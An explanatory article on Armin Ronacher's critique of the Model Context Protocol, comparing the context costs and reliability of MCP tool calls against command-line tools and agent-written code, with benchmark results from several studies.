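# Armin Ronacher's critique of the Model Context Protocol

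## What MCP is and what Ronacher objects to

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as issue trackers, databases or web browsers. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. In July 2025 the programmer Armin Ronacher argued that AI agents do better when they write and run code than when they call many tools through MCP. He has revised the argument several times since.

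Ronacher writes in *About Me* that he created open-source projects including Flask, a popular Python framework for building websites, and spent a decade at the software company Sentry. According to the programme note for Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro's *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (2026), he and Colin Daymond Hanna founded Earendil in 2025, and a year later the company acquired the coding agent Pi and brought in its author, Mario Zechner. Pi deliberately went without MCP support for a long time, but Earendil's *Pi 1.0* announced support in October 2026.

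### How a tool call works

Language models take in and produce text (some also handle images). To open a file, check a forecast or close a bug report, a model needs a *harness*, a program that sends it text, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A model that works this way in a loop, choosing each action after getting the result of the last, is an *agent*.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether it will rain in Sacramento tomorrow, and the harness has a weather tool to offer. The loop that Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex would go like this:

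1. The harness puts together a prompt: general instructions, the user's question, and a *tool definition* for each tool. The definition gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary English, and its parameters, here a latitude and a longitude.
2. The harness has the model process the prompt and produce output. This is *inference*. What comes out is either an answer for the user or a structured request: the name of a tool and a value for each parameter.
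3. If it is a request, the harness carries it out. The model "never runs anything on its own", in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*.
4. The harness appends the request and its result to the prompt.
5. The harness runs the model again on the whole prompt, now longer, and keeps going round until the model produces an answer instead of a request.

So the forecast costs two rounds of inference, one to request it and one to turn the result into an answer.

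Unless a model knows a tool from training, it has only the definition to work from. It cannot see the tool's code, so the wording of the definition matters. In Bolin's own sample, the weather tool is named "get-forecast" and takes coordinates, but its description reads "Get weather alerts for a US state". That is presumably a slip in a blog post, but a model with that definition in its prompt would still have to guess what the tool does.

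Models process text in tokens, fragments that are often a little shorter than a word. Every model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one round of inference, including both input and output. In the basic loop, everything in the list above takes up room in that window. Tool definitions take up room from the first round, whether or not the model ever uses the tools, and each result takes up room once it arrives. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls for a single request and run out of room; Codex deals with this by replacing a long conversation with a shorter version of it. A harness historically couldn't wait to add a definition until it was needed because, as Ronacher explained in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts* (2025), definitions had to be in the system prompt, at the start of the conversation.

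Coding agents usually also have a shell tool. Its main parameter is a command like those a programmer types in a terminal, so a single tool definition lets the model use every command-line tool (CLI) on the machine. These may include gh, GitHub's program for working with its site, where developers store code and track bugs.

### What MCP adds

That loop doesn't need a standard. A developer can write a weather tool for one harness, and many did. But the next harness needs its own weather tool, and the next service needs a tool in every harness. David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, calls this the "M times N problem" in Soria Parra and Li (2025), *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation*. Without a shared protocol, connecting ten applications to fifty services takes five hundred connectors. With one, it takes sixty pieces of software, one per application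 and one per service.

An *MCP server* is a program on the service's side that offers a set of tools to AI applications. It can run on the user's machine or on the internet. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the application keeps one MCP client for each server it connects to. Servers can also offer ready-made prompts with blanks to fill in and *resources*, which Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, describes as content one might want to put into the context. In practice, people mostly use MCP for tools, and the dispute with Ronacher is about them.

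MCP doesn't usually change the model's part of the loop. The harness collects tool definitions from the servers and adds them to the prompt alongside its own, and when the model calls one of those tools, the harness forwards the call to the right server. MCP changes who can write the tools. Soria Parra had been working on ways for Anthropic's staff to get more out of the company's model, Claude, and concluded that he couldn't build everyone's workflow for them. He was also tired of copying text back and forth between the Claude desktop application and his code editor. He wanted people outside an AI application's original development team to be able to extend it. Yoko Li, who interviewed him, had written one server for sending email and was using it from three applications.

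MCP's designers deliberately put the hard parts on the application's side because they expected far fewer applications than servers. Anthropic launched the protocol with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, Postgres and Puppeteer, which controls a web browser. The protocol has changed since Ronacher first wrote about it. joost.blog's *MCP goes stateless* (2026) reports that a release of 28 July 2026 replaced long-lived sessions with plain request and response.

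### One GitHub task, done two ways

In *Tools*, Ronacher (2025) suggests doing a GitHub task through GitHub's MCP server, doing it again with gh, and comparing the two. He doesn't specify a task, but a simple one would be to search a project's repository for every open issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) that mentions a crash, and label each one "crash". Suppose twelve issues match.

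GitHub's MCP server has two tools that are enough for the job, search_issues and issue_write (GitHub, 2026). The model calls search_issues with a query, and the matching issues are added to the context. It then calls issue_write for each issue, each time with the repository's owner and name, the issue number and the labels. If the model makes these calls one at a time, the job takes fourteen rounds of inference: one for the search, twelve for the labels and one to report back. Many models can put several calls into one response, which could reduce this to three rounds. Even then, the model has to write out twelve issue_write calls, copying each issue number from the search result, and the harness adds twelve more results to the context.

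(The labels may cause extra work. Instructions for agents mirrored at git.cynarski.dev warn that the server's label tools can't add an individual label to an issue. The model probably has to send each issue's existing labels along with the new one, or lose them.)

With gh, the model calls the shell tool once, with a command such as this:

```
gh issue list --search "crash" --limit 200 --json number --jq '.[].number' \
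  | xargs gh issue edit --add-label crash
```

The first line fetches the matching issues and reduces the output to their numbers. It fetches only open issues, which is the default according to the manual page for GitHub's *gh issue list*. The vertical bar is a pipe, which feeds the output of one program into the next, so the model doesn't have to copy the numbers. On the second line, gh issue edit labels all the issues, since it accepts several numbers at once, as the manual page for GitHub's *gh-issue-edit* shows. This is still a tool call and still goes through the loop, but it takes two rounds of inference, one to write the command and one to report, and would take the same two for a hundred and fifty issues. The command returns a short list to the context, with the web address of each issue that gh has edited.

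Agents do this kind of work with `gh` in practice. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) reproduces one of Ronacher's own sessions, in which the agent fetched up to a hundred open issues with `gh issue list` and had a second model rate how frustrated the people who wrote them sounded.

The example favors gh slightly. Searching for a word needs no judgement, so no model has to read the issues before they are labelled. If the task were to label issues that *describe* a crash, in whatever words, a model would have to read them all, and gh's advantage would shrink. The command also requires gh to be installed and logged in, and the model to know its options. Without an explicit limit, for instance, gh returns at most thirty issues. A month after proposing the experiment, Ronacher conceded in *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools* (2025) that command-line tools vary by platform and version and sometimes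 lack documentation, and that his agents routinely failed the first time they used one.

Ronacher tells readers they will "almost certainly" find that gh uses context far more efficiently and reaches the intended result sooner. The July post has no token counts for the comparison, no timings and no named model, and it refers to "my data" without including the data. Readers also can't simply rerun the 2025 experiment today, because the server has changed. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several of its issue tools, so issue_write now does what create_issue and update_issue used to do separately.

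### The objections of July 2025

Ronacher hadn't found MCP to work as advertised, though he says at the outset that he doesn't dislike the idea. He lists two flaws.

One objection concerns *composition*, which means feeding the result of one operation into another. Ronacher writes that MCP "isn't truly composable" because most composition "happens through inference". In the GitHub example, the model copies issue numbers from the search result into the next calls, which a pipe would do mechanically. Harnesses in mid-2025 relied on the model to pass results between MCP tools in this way.

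Two months earlier, MCP's advocates had counted this as a strength. In their conversation, Soria Parra and Li talk enthusiastically about a model chaining tools from different servers. Li's example would detect a cat on the kitchen counter, shout at it through a speech service and then email her about it. Soria Parra sees "a lot of power in using LLMs for these orchestration tasks". They are right that a model can connect two tools whose developers never heard of each other, but Ronacher objects that it has to do so afresh every time, which uses more inference.

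The other flaw he sees is that MCP takes too much context. He says it needs lengthy tool definitions up front, and that each call then uses more context than writing and running code would. A harness that keeps definitions out of the prompt until the model needs them reduces the up-front text but doesn't shrink bulky results. GitHub's server already lets users switch groups of tools on and off, partly to reduce the context they take up.

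Later in the same post, Ronacher raises a third concern, reliability, which he doesn't number among the flaws but discusses at greater length than either of them. People automate a task when they have worked it out once or twice and want it repeated many times. If every repetition relies on inference, any one of them may go wrong, and checking the output can take almost as long as doing the work by hand. A person can instead review a script once and then run it hundreds of times without inference. This isn't strictly an objection to MCP, since it applies equally to an agent that types gh commands one by one and reads each result before the next. It bears on MCP because, in Ronacher's experience, MCP tools were very hard to call from a script, because their makers had written them for a model to call.

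Ronacher acknowledged that he had tested MCP mostly in programming work. Some readers had told him that it might make more sense elsewhere, such as for automating a specialised task in a financial company. He disagreed and said his criticism also applied to tasks outside programming, but he limited it to MCP "in its current form".

### The posts in order

Ronacher set out his position, and its later changes, in five posts on his blog:

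- **3 July 2025,** *Tools*: the two flaws, the worry about repeated tasks, and the advice to have models write code instead.
- **18 August 2025,** *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*: the weaknesses of command-line tools, and the idea of an MCP server with a single tool that accepts code.
- **13 December 2025,** *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*: he moves from MCP servers to *skills*, short summaries in the context that point to files of instructions.
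- **31 January 2026,** *Pi*: praise for Pi, by then the coding agent he used almost exclusively, which left out MCP by design.
- **6 October 2026,** *What is Codemode*: why Pi now supports MCP after all, with the model calling the tools from code.

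## How much context MCP tools use

Ronacher published no token counts to support his complaint about context. Others have since measured two sources of token use, the tool definitions that a harness loads at the start and the results that each call adds. Changes that reduce one often don't reduce the other.

### Definitions

In *What if you don't need MCP at all?* (2025), Mario Zechner, who wrote Pi, counted the tokens in the tool definitions of two popular servers that let an agent control a web browser. Playwright MCP's 21 tools took 13,700 tokens, and Chrome DevTools MCP's 26 tools took 18,000. He instead wrote a few short scripts and a 225-token README that explains them to the agent. Ronacher says the server from Sentry, his former employer, takes about 8,000 tokens, and he considers that server one of the better designed.

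Zechner's comparison is uneven, as he more or less admits, because his scripts cover only what he does with a browser, while the servers have to suit everyone. The README can also be short because one of the scripts runs whatever JavaScript the model writes, and the model already knows JavaScript.

Together, the three servers would take 39,700 tokens, about a fifth of the 200,000-token window that Zechner's percentages imply. Some windows are now much larger. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) tested a model from the DeepSeek-V4 family, whose makers advertise a million-token context. The same definitions would fill about 4% of that window.

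So space matters less than it did, at least with such models. The bill is another matter, because in the basic loop the harness sends the definitions again in every round of inference. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) multiplies the number of rounds by the combined length of all the definitions: 120 tools at 395 tokens each, over 30 rounds, come to 1.42 million tokens. (395 isn't a high guess. Zechner's two browser servers average more than 650 tokens per tool.)

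### Results

Suppose the prompt starts at D tokens, definitions included, and the model makes n calls one after another, each returning r tokens. In the first round the model reads D tokens, in the second D + r, and in the last, when it writes its answer, D + nr. Over all n + 1 rounds, and ignoring the model's own output, it reads

(n + 1)D + r·n(n + 1)/2

In an invented example, a model starts with a 20,000-token prompt and makes ten calls that return 2,000 tokens each, reading 330,000 tokens in total. If it instead writes one script that makes the same ten calls and prints 500 tokens, it reads 20,000 tokens and then 20,500, for a total of 40,500, or about an eighth as many.

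Parallel calls remove most of that difference. If the model requests all ten at once, it reads 20,000 tokens and then 40,000, for a total of 60,000.

Caching also helps, but it lowers only the price. Providers charge less for text they processed in an earlier round. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 90% discount, which it describes as close to what the providers in the study offer. At that rate the ten successive calls cost the same as 69,000 full-price tokens and the script the same as 22,500, so the calls cost about three times as much as the script instead of eight times. The cached text still takes up space, so by the end the successive calls have filled 40,000 tokens of the window, compared with 20,500 for the script.

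*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex with a single tool that runs code in place of their usual tools. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, this cost 7 to 25% less in three of four combinations of agent and task type and 14% more in the fourth, though only two of the reductions were statistically significant. Pass rates hardly changed. The study compared running code with using ordinary coding tools, rather than the command line with MCP, but it suggests that savings in everyday programming work will be well below eightfold.

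### Tests of MCP against the command line

People who have compared the two directly disagree about which is cheaper.

An MCP server can cost about as much to use as a command-line tool that does the same thing. For *MCP vs CLI*, Zechner (2025) wrote a program that lets an agent operate debuggers and other terminal applications, with both an MCP and a command-line version. Claude Code did three tasks ten times with each version, and all 60 runs succeeded. The MCP runs cost $19.45 and took 51 minutes, while the command-line runs cost $19.95 and took 66 minutes. Claude Code had a second model check every shell command for malice, but not MCP calls. Zechner concluded that both can be efficient and that "the protocol is just plumbing". However, his server had only one tool and returned plain text, so it lacked the bulk that people usually complain about.

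Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP vs. CLI*, ran a larger test of this kind at Scale Labs. They used 50 long office tasks, most of which needed 50 to 100 tool calls, and ran each task at least four times with each interface. They generated the commands from the MCP definitions so that neither interface had better tools. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved about as many tasks either way (roughly one in seven, judging by the costs). Opus cost less with MCP, at $2.84 a run against $3.52, while GPT-5.5 cost less with the command line, at $2.11 against $3.51.

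Hou and colleagues attribute this reversal to the harnesses. They ran Opus in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to files, and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which resends them with each call. This resending accounts for the r·n(n + 1)/2 part of the formula, and a harness can avoid much of it without giving up MCP. Zechner's claim that MCP results must pass through the agent's context before anything can save them to disk is true of a simple harness, but evidently not of every harness.

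Shi and colleagues also matched the tools exactly, in simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Across six models, neither MCP nor commands did consistently better. One model, Qwen3-14B, used 54,900 more tokens per household task with MCP than with commands, and 35,000 fewer per shopping task. But each command performed a single action, and models couldn't pipe one command into another, so the test left out the advantage of commands that Ronacher cares about most.

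GitHub's real server does worse, at least in the test closest to the experiment that Ronacher proposed. In 2026 the developer Kun Chen had Claude Sonnet 4.6 do 17 GitHub tasks five times under each of five conditions, 425 runs in all:

| Condition | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| gh | 86% | $0.054 |
| GitHub's MCP server | 87% | $0.148 |
| The same server with tool search | 82% | $0.147 |
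| The same server called from code | 84% | $0.101 |
| Chen's own command-line tool | 100% | $0.050 |

Chen promotes his own tool, so the last row needs an outside check. The other rows are more convincing because he has no obvious stake in gh, which cost a little over a third as much as the MCP server and succeeded about as often. Chen also reports an earlier test by Mao and Pradhan that favored MCP. In 756 runs, agents succeeded 92% of the time with MCP and 83% with a command line, which used 2.9 times as many billed tokens. But Mao and Pradhan generated their commands automatically from API specifications, so their test has little bearing on a mature program like gh.

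Alier Forment and colleagues also used GitHub, but spread their runs over seven harnesses and five models, mostly with one run per combination. The agent had to find an issue, patch a file, open a pull request and do a few related tasks, and the researchers inspected the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report. In thirteen cases they could compare the same harness and model with GitHub's MCP server and with gh. The MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the gh run, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the thirteen ratios fell within the variation they found when they repeated a run. The harness made a much bigger difference. With no MCP server attached to either, Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as Pi, though that figure is based on only two Claude Code runs.

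Webmaster Ramos's *Everyone Says MCP Beats CLI. The AWS Benchmark Disagrees* shows how much the details matter. Ramos gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five read-only tasks on a live account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and at first the command line did much worse than MCP. On one task, the model using the command line kept asking for data from 2025 because it didn't know the date. The MCP server happened to pass on AWS's response headers, which contain the date. On another, the model tried the right command first, but Ramos's own list of permitted commands blocked it, and the model then made dozens of calls instead of one.

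Ramos fixed both problems, let the model send commands in batches, wrote a longer tool description and ran every task ten times each way. The improved command-line tool used 43 to 60% fewer input tokens than the MCP server on every task. Success rates were equal except for one run that failed because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. The work took about half a day, and Ramos expects each new service to take as long, so Ramos recommends MCP for a few hundred runs a day and a custom tool for hundreds of thousands. At the prices in the post, saving 8,000 tokens on each of a million daily runs would save $24,000 a day, not Ramos's figure of $24.

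Ramos was responding to a widely repeated claim that MCP uses 10 to 32 times as many tokens as the command line. The claim comes from Scalekit, which sells authentication software for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how developers connect them. Scalekit tested one service, GitHub, with a server that loaded 43 tool definitions. Ramos says the test had a sample of one, while Firecrawl's *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* reports 75 runs. The 32-fold difference comes from asking which language a repository uses, which took 44,026 tokens with MCP and 1,365 without. Such a short question is close to the worst case for MCP, since nearly everything the model reads is definitions it doesn't need.

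Ronacher was probably right about GitHub's server, at least for a harness that loads all of its tools. The tests don't show that MCP itself carries a fixed context penalty.

### Better servers and deferred loading

One reply to Ronacher is that people should build better servers. Zechner makes this argument himself in his August test, where he calls many servers "badly designed wrappers that dump unnecessary JSON everywhere". AWS's main server supports this reply, since it publishes two tools by default, and one of them accepts any AWS command, or up to twenty at once.

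In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues tested agents on 729 office tasks. Agents with a terminal succeeded 73 to 79% of the time, depending on the model, while agents with MCP tools succeeded only 33 to 39% of the time. Bechard and colleagues attribute the gap to the servers' tools, not the protocol. One server had 83 tools and still lacked what many tasks required, such as a way to order an item from a catalogue. The MCP agents came closest to matching the terminal agents on the platform whose server had just seven general-purpose tools. A server's author can therefore err by writing definitions that take up too much context or tools that do too little.

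The other reply is *deferred tool loading*, which keeps definitions out of the context until the model searches for them. Anthropic introduced it in late 2025, and it has since spread. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now by default loads only tool names and the servers' own instructions at the start, with exceptions for older models and some third-party deployments. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes two variants. Codex ranks tools by how well their text matches the model's query. Another agent, Hermes, replaces definitions only when they would fill more than 10% of the window, using three tools that search for, describe and call the deferred ones.

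Alier Forment and colleagues found that Hermes, which defers tool definitions, used a median of 70,836 input tokens per MCP run, against 216,986 for harnesses that sent all 44 of GitHub's definitions every time. They warn that this compares one harness with four others. Hermes also used fairly few tokens with no MCP server attached, so deferral can't explain the whole difference. They list Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses that sent everything, though both should have deferred by default. Their set-up may have fallen under one of the exceptions, but it's still worth checking what a harness sends. In Chen's GitHub test, tool search saved a tenth of a cent per task. In his browser test it cut the cost by only 4%, because the agent needed 7.5 turns on average instead of 6.2.

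Even if deferral cut the starting prompt in the invented example from 20,000 tokens to 10,000, the ten successive calls would still use 220,000 tokens, plus whatever the search added.

### Ronacher's answer

Ronacher wrote about deferred loading in December 2025, when it was new and he was moving to skills. Deferred loading had not changed his mind about MCP.

Ronacher explains that in training, a model sees tool definitions between special markers in the system prompt and learns to call a tool when the situation fits its definition. That is why a harness had to load its tools at the start. It could rewrite the system prompt later, but the model would lose its earlier reasoning and the provider's cache would no longer match. With Anthropic's models, the user would then pay the full rate for the whole conversation again, plus a charge for writing it to the cache.

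Anthropic's version of deferred loading avoided part of this problem. The harness still declared every tool in advance, but the definitions entered the conversation only when the model found them. As far as Ronacher knew, the set of tools still couldn't change during a conversation, and the model could find them only by matching text patterns. Deferred loading also required a lot of engineering by the provider.

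A skill adds only a short summary to the context, not a tool definition, though the summaries take up context in every session. When the model reads a skill's instructions, it learns how to do something with tools it already has, mainly the shell, so what it learned in training about running and chaining commands still applies. Ronacher found that skills worked better for him than deferred MCP tools, but he presents this as his own experience and gives no measurements. Zechner likes the idea of skills, but he tells his agent which README to read because he found that it didn't reliably discover skills by itself.

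An obvious compromise is to keep the MCP servers but have the agent call them from the shell. Peter Steinberger's program mcporter does this by reading the user's MCP configuration and making each server's tools available as commands. When Ronacher tried it, the model had no information about which tools existed. He could describe them in a skill, but the skill had to stay accurate, and the people who run MCP servers feel free to change their tools at any time. Sentry's server at one point switched its query syntax to natural language. That was a big improvement for an agent reading the current definition, but Ronacher's written instructions still described the old syntax, and he took a while to notice that they were causing problems.

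He also noticed that developers were cutting their tool descriptions to save tokens. The shortened descriptions were often still too long to load at the start but too short to teach a model how to use the tool, so he ended up writing the manual himself.

His solution was to have the agent write its own tools and keep them as skills. He never got Sentry's server to work through mcporter, so Claude maintains a Sentry skill for him. He admits the skill is probably quite buggy, but he can ask the agent to fix it when it breaks, and nobody else can change it. He expected dynamic loading to catch on eventually, though he thought MCP would first need stable tools, summaries like the ones skills have, and built-in manuals.

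Some of this had changed by the time Pi 1.0 came out in October 2026. Earendil's *You Said No MCP!* (2026) describes new models that accept deferred tools and system messages in the middle of a conversation. Pi 1.0 supports both, so a harness no longer has to supply them all at the start. Pi 1.0 also has what Earendil calls cache warming for Anthropic's models, which presumably keeps a stored prompt from expiring.

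The servers had changed less. Earendil complains that many developers still build them for harnesses that load every tool at once, and still trim their output to short text to save tokens. It would rather have servers return structured data and document their tools well enough for a model to find the right one. Changing a tool's description should now do less harm, because a model that looks up the definition just before using the tool gets the current one. Such changes can still break scripts or skills written for an earlier version.

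## Why Ronacher prefers code to chains of tool calls

Ronacher's argument for code starts from his concern about reliability. Programmers talk about replacing themselves with a shell script. As Ronacher sees it, people now try to replace themselves with a language model instead, and they run into problems of cost, speed and reliability before MCP even comes into it. Spelled out, his point about repeated tasks has four steps:

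1. Automation pays when a task recurs.
2. If a model does the task by inference, someone has to check the result every time.
3. If a model writes a program to do the task, someone can review the program once and then rerun it.
4. So the model should write the program, and then judge what the program produced.

His simplest example is arithmetic. A model can calculate to some extent, but it does better when it writes the calculation in Python. A person can then review the formula instead of the answer and rely on Python to do the sums.

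How much time a program saves depends on the number of items. Suppose each item takes time i to do by inference and c to check, while a program takes w to write and r to review. If running the program takes almost no time, it is faster overall once the number of items exceeds (w + r)/(i + c). For example, if writing and reviewing the program takes an hour, and doing and checking each item by inference takes two minutes, the program is faster for more than 30 items. Ronacher gives no such figures, but the longer each item takes to check, the fewer items are needed for the program to save time.

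The model may as well handle a single item directly if it will never come up again. But a one-off job can still involve repetition, such as adding the same label to each of the twelve GitHub issues.

### How much checking inference needs

People don't have to check every item. They could check a sample, and whether that's safe depends on what the errors look like.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting ledgers and subtitle files. Each model had to make an edit and then reverse it, for example splitting a ledger into one file per category and then merging the files. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten of these round trips, the three best models had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Laban and colleagues describe the damage as "sparse but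 severe errors".

Converting a document takes one pass, so the score after a single round trip is a fairer guide to Ronacher's kind of task. The same three models scored 94 to 97% on that measure. Stronger models have come out since and probably lose less. But when a loss of a few percent is spread across a whole archive, checking a sample can miss it.

Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and for running code, and scores fell another 6 points on average. This is weak evidence against Ronacher's preference for code, because the researchers deliberately excluded tasks that a short program could do, and the models mostly rewrote the files themselves instead of running code.

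A program makes mistakes too, but it tends to make the same mistake on every input of the same kind. Checking ten examples will usually reveal the mistake, unless that kind of input is rare.

### Converting the blog

Ronacher had long put off converting his blog from reStructuredText to Markdown (both are ways of writing formatted documents in plain text). He didn't trust a model to rewrite the posts, because it might run out of context and start inventing text or slightly changing his wording. Instead he had a model write three scripts:

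- A conversion script turned each post into a syntax tree, a data structure that records which parts are headings, paragraphs, links and so on. It converted that tree into a Markdown tree and rendered the result as HTML, the format that browsers display.
- A comparison script checked the new HTML against the old. The model also had to work out which differences were acceptable. Footnotes, for example, came out differently because the two formats' libraries render them differently.
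- An analysis script went through the differences across hundreds of files, so that the model could go back and improve the conversion.

The agent then ran these in a loop. It started with 10 posts and moved on to all of them once the differences were small. Ronacher came back after maybe 30 minutes and found the result pretty acceptable. He had another model review the code and the changes, and did spot checks himself. He concluded that at worst there would be minor errors in Markdown syntax, with the text itself intact.

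Ronacher says that 15 documents and 150 took about the same effort. The model read only the differences that the comparison script hadn't filtered out, not the posts themselves. If the converter mishandled some kind of link, the model had to fix that once, however many posts contained one. So inference grew with the number of rounds and the size of the sample, but hardly with the size of the archive. This works as long as extra posts bring few new kinds of problem, which is likely for a blog with one author.

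The task also suited the method because Ronacher had the old HTML for every post. A script compared each new version with the old one, so he didn't have to rely on reviewing the program. Most tasks don't come with correct outputs to compare against. Even here, the model had also written the list of differences to ignore, so a bad entry in that list could have hidden the same error in every post.

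### What a review can miss

A program that passes review can still fail on an input nobody thought of. In the Hacker News discussion of Ronacher's July post, one reader described turning a prompt into an ordinary application, which then "cannot deal with unknown situations". Claude Code was much slower but could try something else. The reader settled on having the agent run the application and repair its code when it failed. That's a sensible compromise when failures are visible, but if the program returns a wrong answer without an error, nobody will know to repair it.

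Review also requires someone who can read code. Ronacher hopes that a model could explain a script in ordinary language so that non-developers could use this approach too. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports a test of a similar idea, in which marketing and sales professionals saw plain-language explanations of AI-written data analyses. The researchers repeatedly told them that the AI often makes mistakes, and asked them to find some. They often missed critical flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to spot. Splitting the explanations into clear steps and listing alternatives helped, but participants still struggled.

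This is a problem for Ronacher's hope more than for his own practice, since he can read the scripts. It isn't a reason to prefer chains of tool calls, because the same people might do no better at checking an answer that was produced without a program.

### Known and unknown web pages

Ronacher gives one clear example of a task where code can't easily replace inference, which is navigating unfamiliar web pages with Playwright MCP. This browser server is built on a library that scripts can also use directly, but on an unfamiliar page the agent has to read and understand the content, choose the next button, and then repeat the process on the next page. *Beyond Domains* (2026) describes the same trade-off for web agents generally, where working step by step is flexible but may require a separate model call for each basic action.

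If the agent already has information about the page, perhaps from reading the code of a site the user is developing, it can write a Playwright script that performs many steps in one run. Ronacher found this significantly quicker, and the scripts generally worked.

Pamela Fox reported the same experience in the Hacker News discussion. Fox started building an agent for LinkedIn with the Playwright MCP server, found it slow and flaky, and rewrote the agent with direct Playwright calls. LinkedIn isn't Fox's own site, so "known" here must mean that someone has worked out the page's structure in advance. Fox still thought MCP servers were good for trying out ideas and for one-off jobs.

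How many web tasks really need a model at every step? Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, went through the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted shops, forums and other sites. They judged that a program written in advance could complete 81% of them with no model at run time. For the others, the program would call a model at fixed points, to classify a piece of text for example, but the model wouldn't choose the next action. (Their main concern is security, since text on a web page can mislead an agent that is deciding what to do.)

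Piet and colleagues' finding depends heavily on the assumption that each site offers documented functions for operations such as adding a product to a cart, and most sites don't. With only a browser, a click at the same spot might open a product on one page and buy it on another. They also analysed the tasks without building an agent to do them, so 81% is an estimate of what would be possible. If they are right, much of Ronacher's exception comes from the lack of a proper interface. With one, the exception would cover only open-ended exploration and tasks whose instructions turn up along the way.

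### Trouble on the command line

By August, Ronacher had found problems that complicated his advice to use command-line tools. The tools differed between platforms and versions, and Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models sometimes had trouble putting newlines or control characters into a shell command. The models had more trouble with tools whose syntax was unfamiliar. Claude Code's safety check on each shell command also added a delay, which mattered when a job took many turns.

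Ronacher had particular trouble with programs that stay open and wait for input, such as the debugger LLDB. An agent can run LLDB inside tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions going in the background. It uses one tmux command to send keystrokes, waits a moment, and uses another to capture the screen. Ronacher found agents quite good at combining these commands but bad at keeping track of the session, and a small mistake could force them to start over. In one of his tests, the agent renamed the session halfway through, then lost track of it and never closed it.

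An MCP server can maintain a session on its own because it can keep running between calls. But switching to ordinary MCP tools would have meant giving up composition, so Ronacher proposed a server with a single tool that accepts Python code. The server runs the code in an interpreter that stays open, so anything the code creates in one call, including a running program, remains available in the next.

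### Debugging with one tool

Ronacher's public example, pexpect-mcp, uses an old Python library called pexpect. A pexpect script starts an interactive program, waits for certain text to appear, and sends a reply. The library's main class has 36 functions, which a conventional server might offer as separate tools. Even copying a file to another computer would then take three calls to start the copy, wait for the password prompt, and send the password. In Python, the model can send all three steps together as three lines of code. Models' training data also includes a lot of pexpect code, so the tool's description can be short.

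Ronacher asked Claude Code to use this server to debug a small C program that crashed. The agent started LLDB, ran the program, and examined the variables where it crashed. The program was trying to store a score in a list without having set aside memory for it. Ronacher then had the agent save its commands as a Python script and run the script in a fresh session. He reports that the original debugging took about 45 seconds and about 7 tool calls, while the rerun took less than 5 seconds and one call.

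The session he printed doesn't quite match. It contains 14 calls to the Python tool, two of which ended in errors, and two more calls to list and read files. Perhaps he timed a different run. The agent also read the program's source code partway through and said it could see the bugs before using the debugger to examine the crash.

The bigger problem is that the second run only repeats the commands that had already found the bug, so it's no surprise that it was faster. The demonstration does show that an agent can easily turn a debugging session into a script. That helps when a difficult bug forces someone to restart the debugger many times, and a person can run the script without an agent or MCP. But it isn't a benchmark of debugging, and Ronacher didn't time the same task with tmux or a conventional MCP server. Zechner's test of a similar one-tool server against the command line comes closer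 to a benchmark.

Ronacher originally set out to replace Playwright's MCP server. In the July discussion he said that, in his experience, Sonnet 4 could handle fewer than 15 tools, and that Playwright's server alone reached that limit. His replacement, playwrightess, replaces about 30 tools with one that accepts JavaScript. In the printed example, the agent opens his blog with one call and collects the links with another. The agent can also gather data from many pages in a loop, with no inference between pages.

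Ronacher said playwrightess did not yet perform better than Playwright MCP. It led the model to write scripts that were too long, and he hadn't found the right balance between taking screenshots and extracting text.

### What researchers have found

Ronacher calls the one-tool design "not so novel". A reader had already linked under his July post to *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that agents should act by writing Python. An agent in the paper's system, CodeAct, writes some code, sees the output or the error message, and then writes more.

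Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Code gave the best success rate for 12 of the models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74% of the tasks with code and 54% with the next best format, and took 5.5 turns on average instead of 7.7. Most of the open models solved few of the tasks in any format.

Those models are now very old. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compared code with structured calls on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Code did at least as well for 11 of them. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote a backslash and the letter n where their scripts needed real line breaks, even though the prompt warned against it. These failures pulled the average for code slightly below the average for structured calls, 77.0% against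 78.6%. Ronacher had much the same trouble with shell commands.

A model can also fail when it has to make many structured calls at once, but succeed when it can write a loop. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to make 100 calls at once, it failed every test case with structured calls and passed every one with code. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls with either method.

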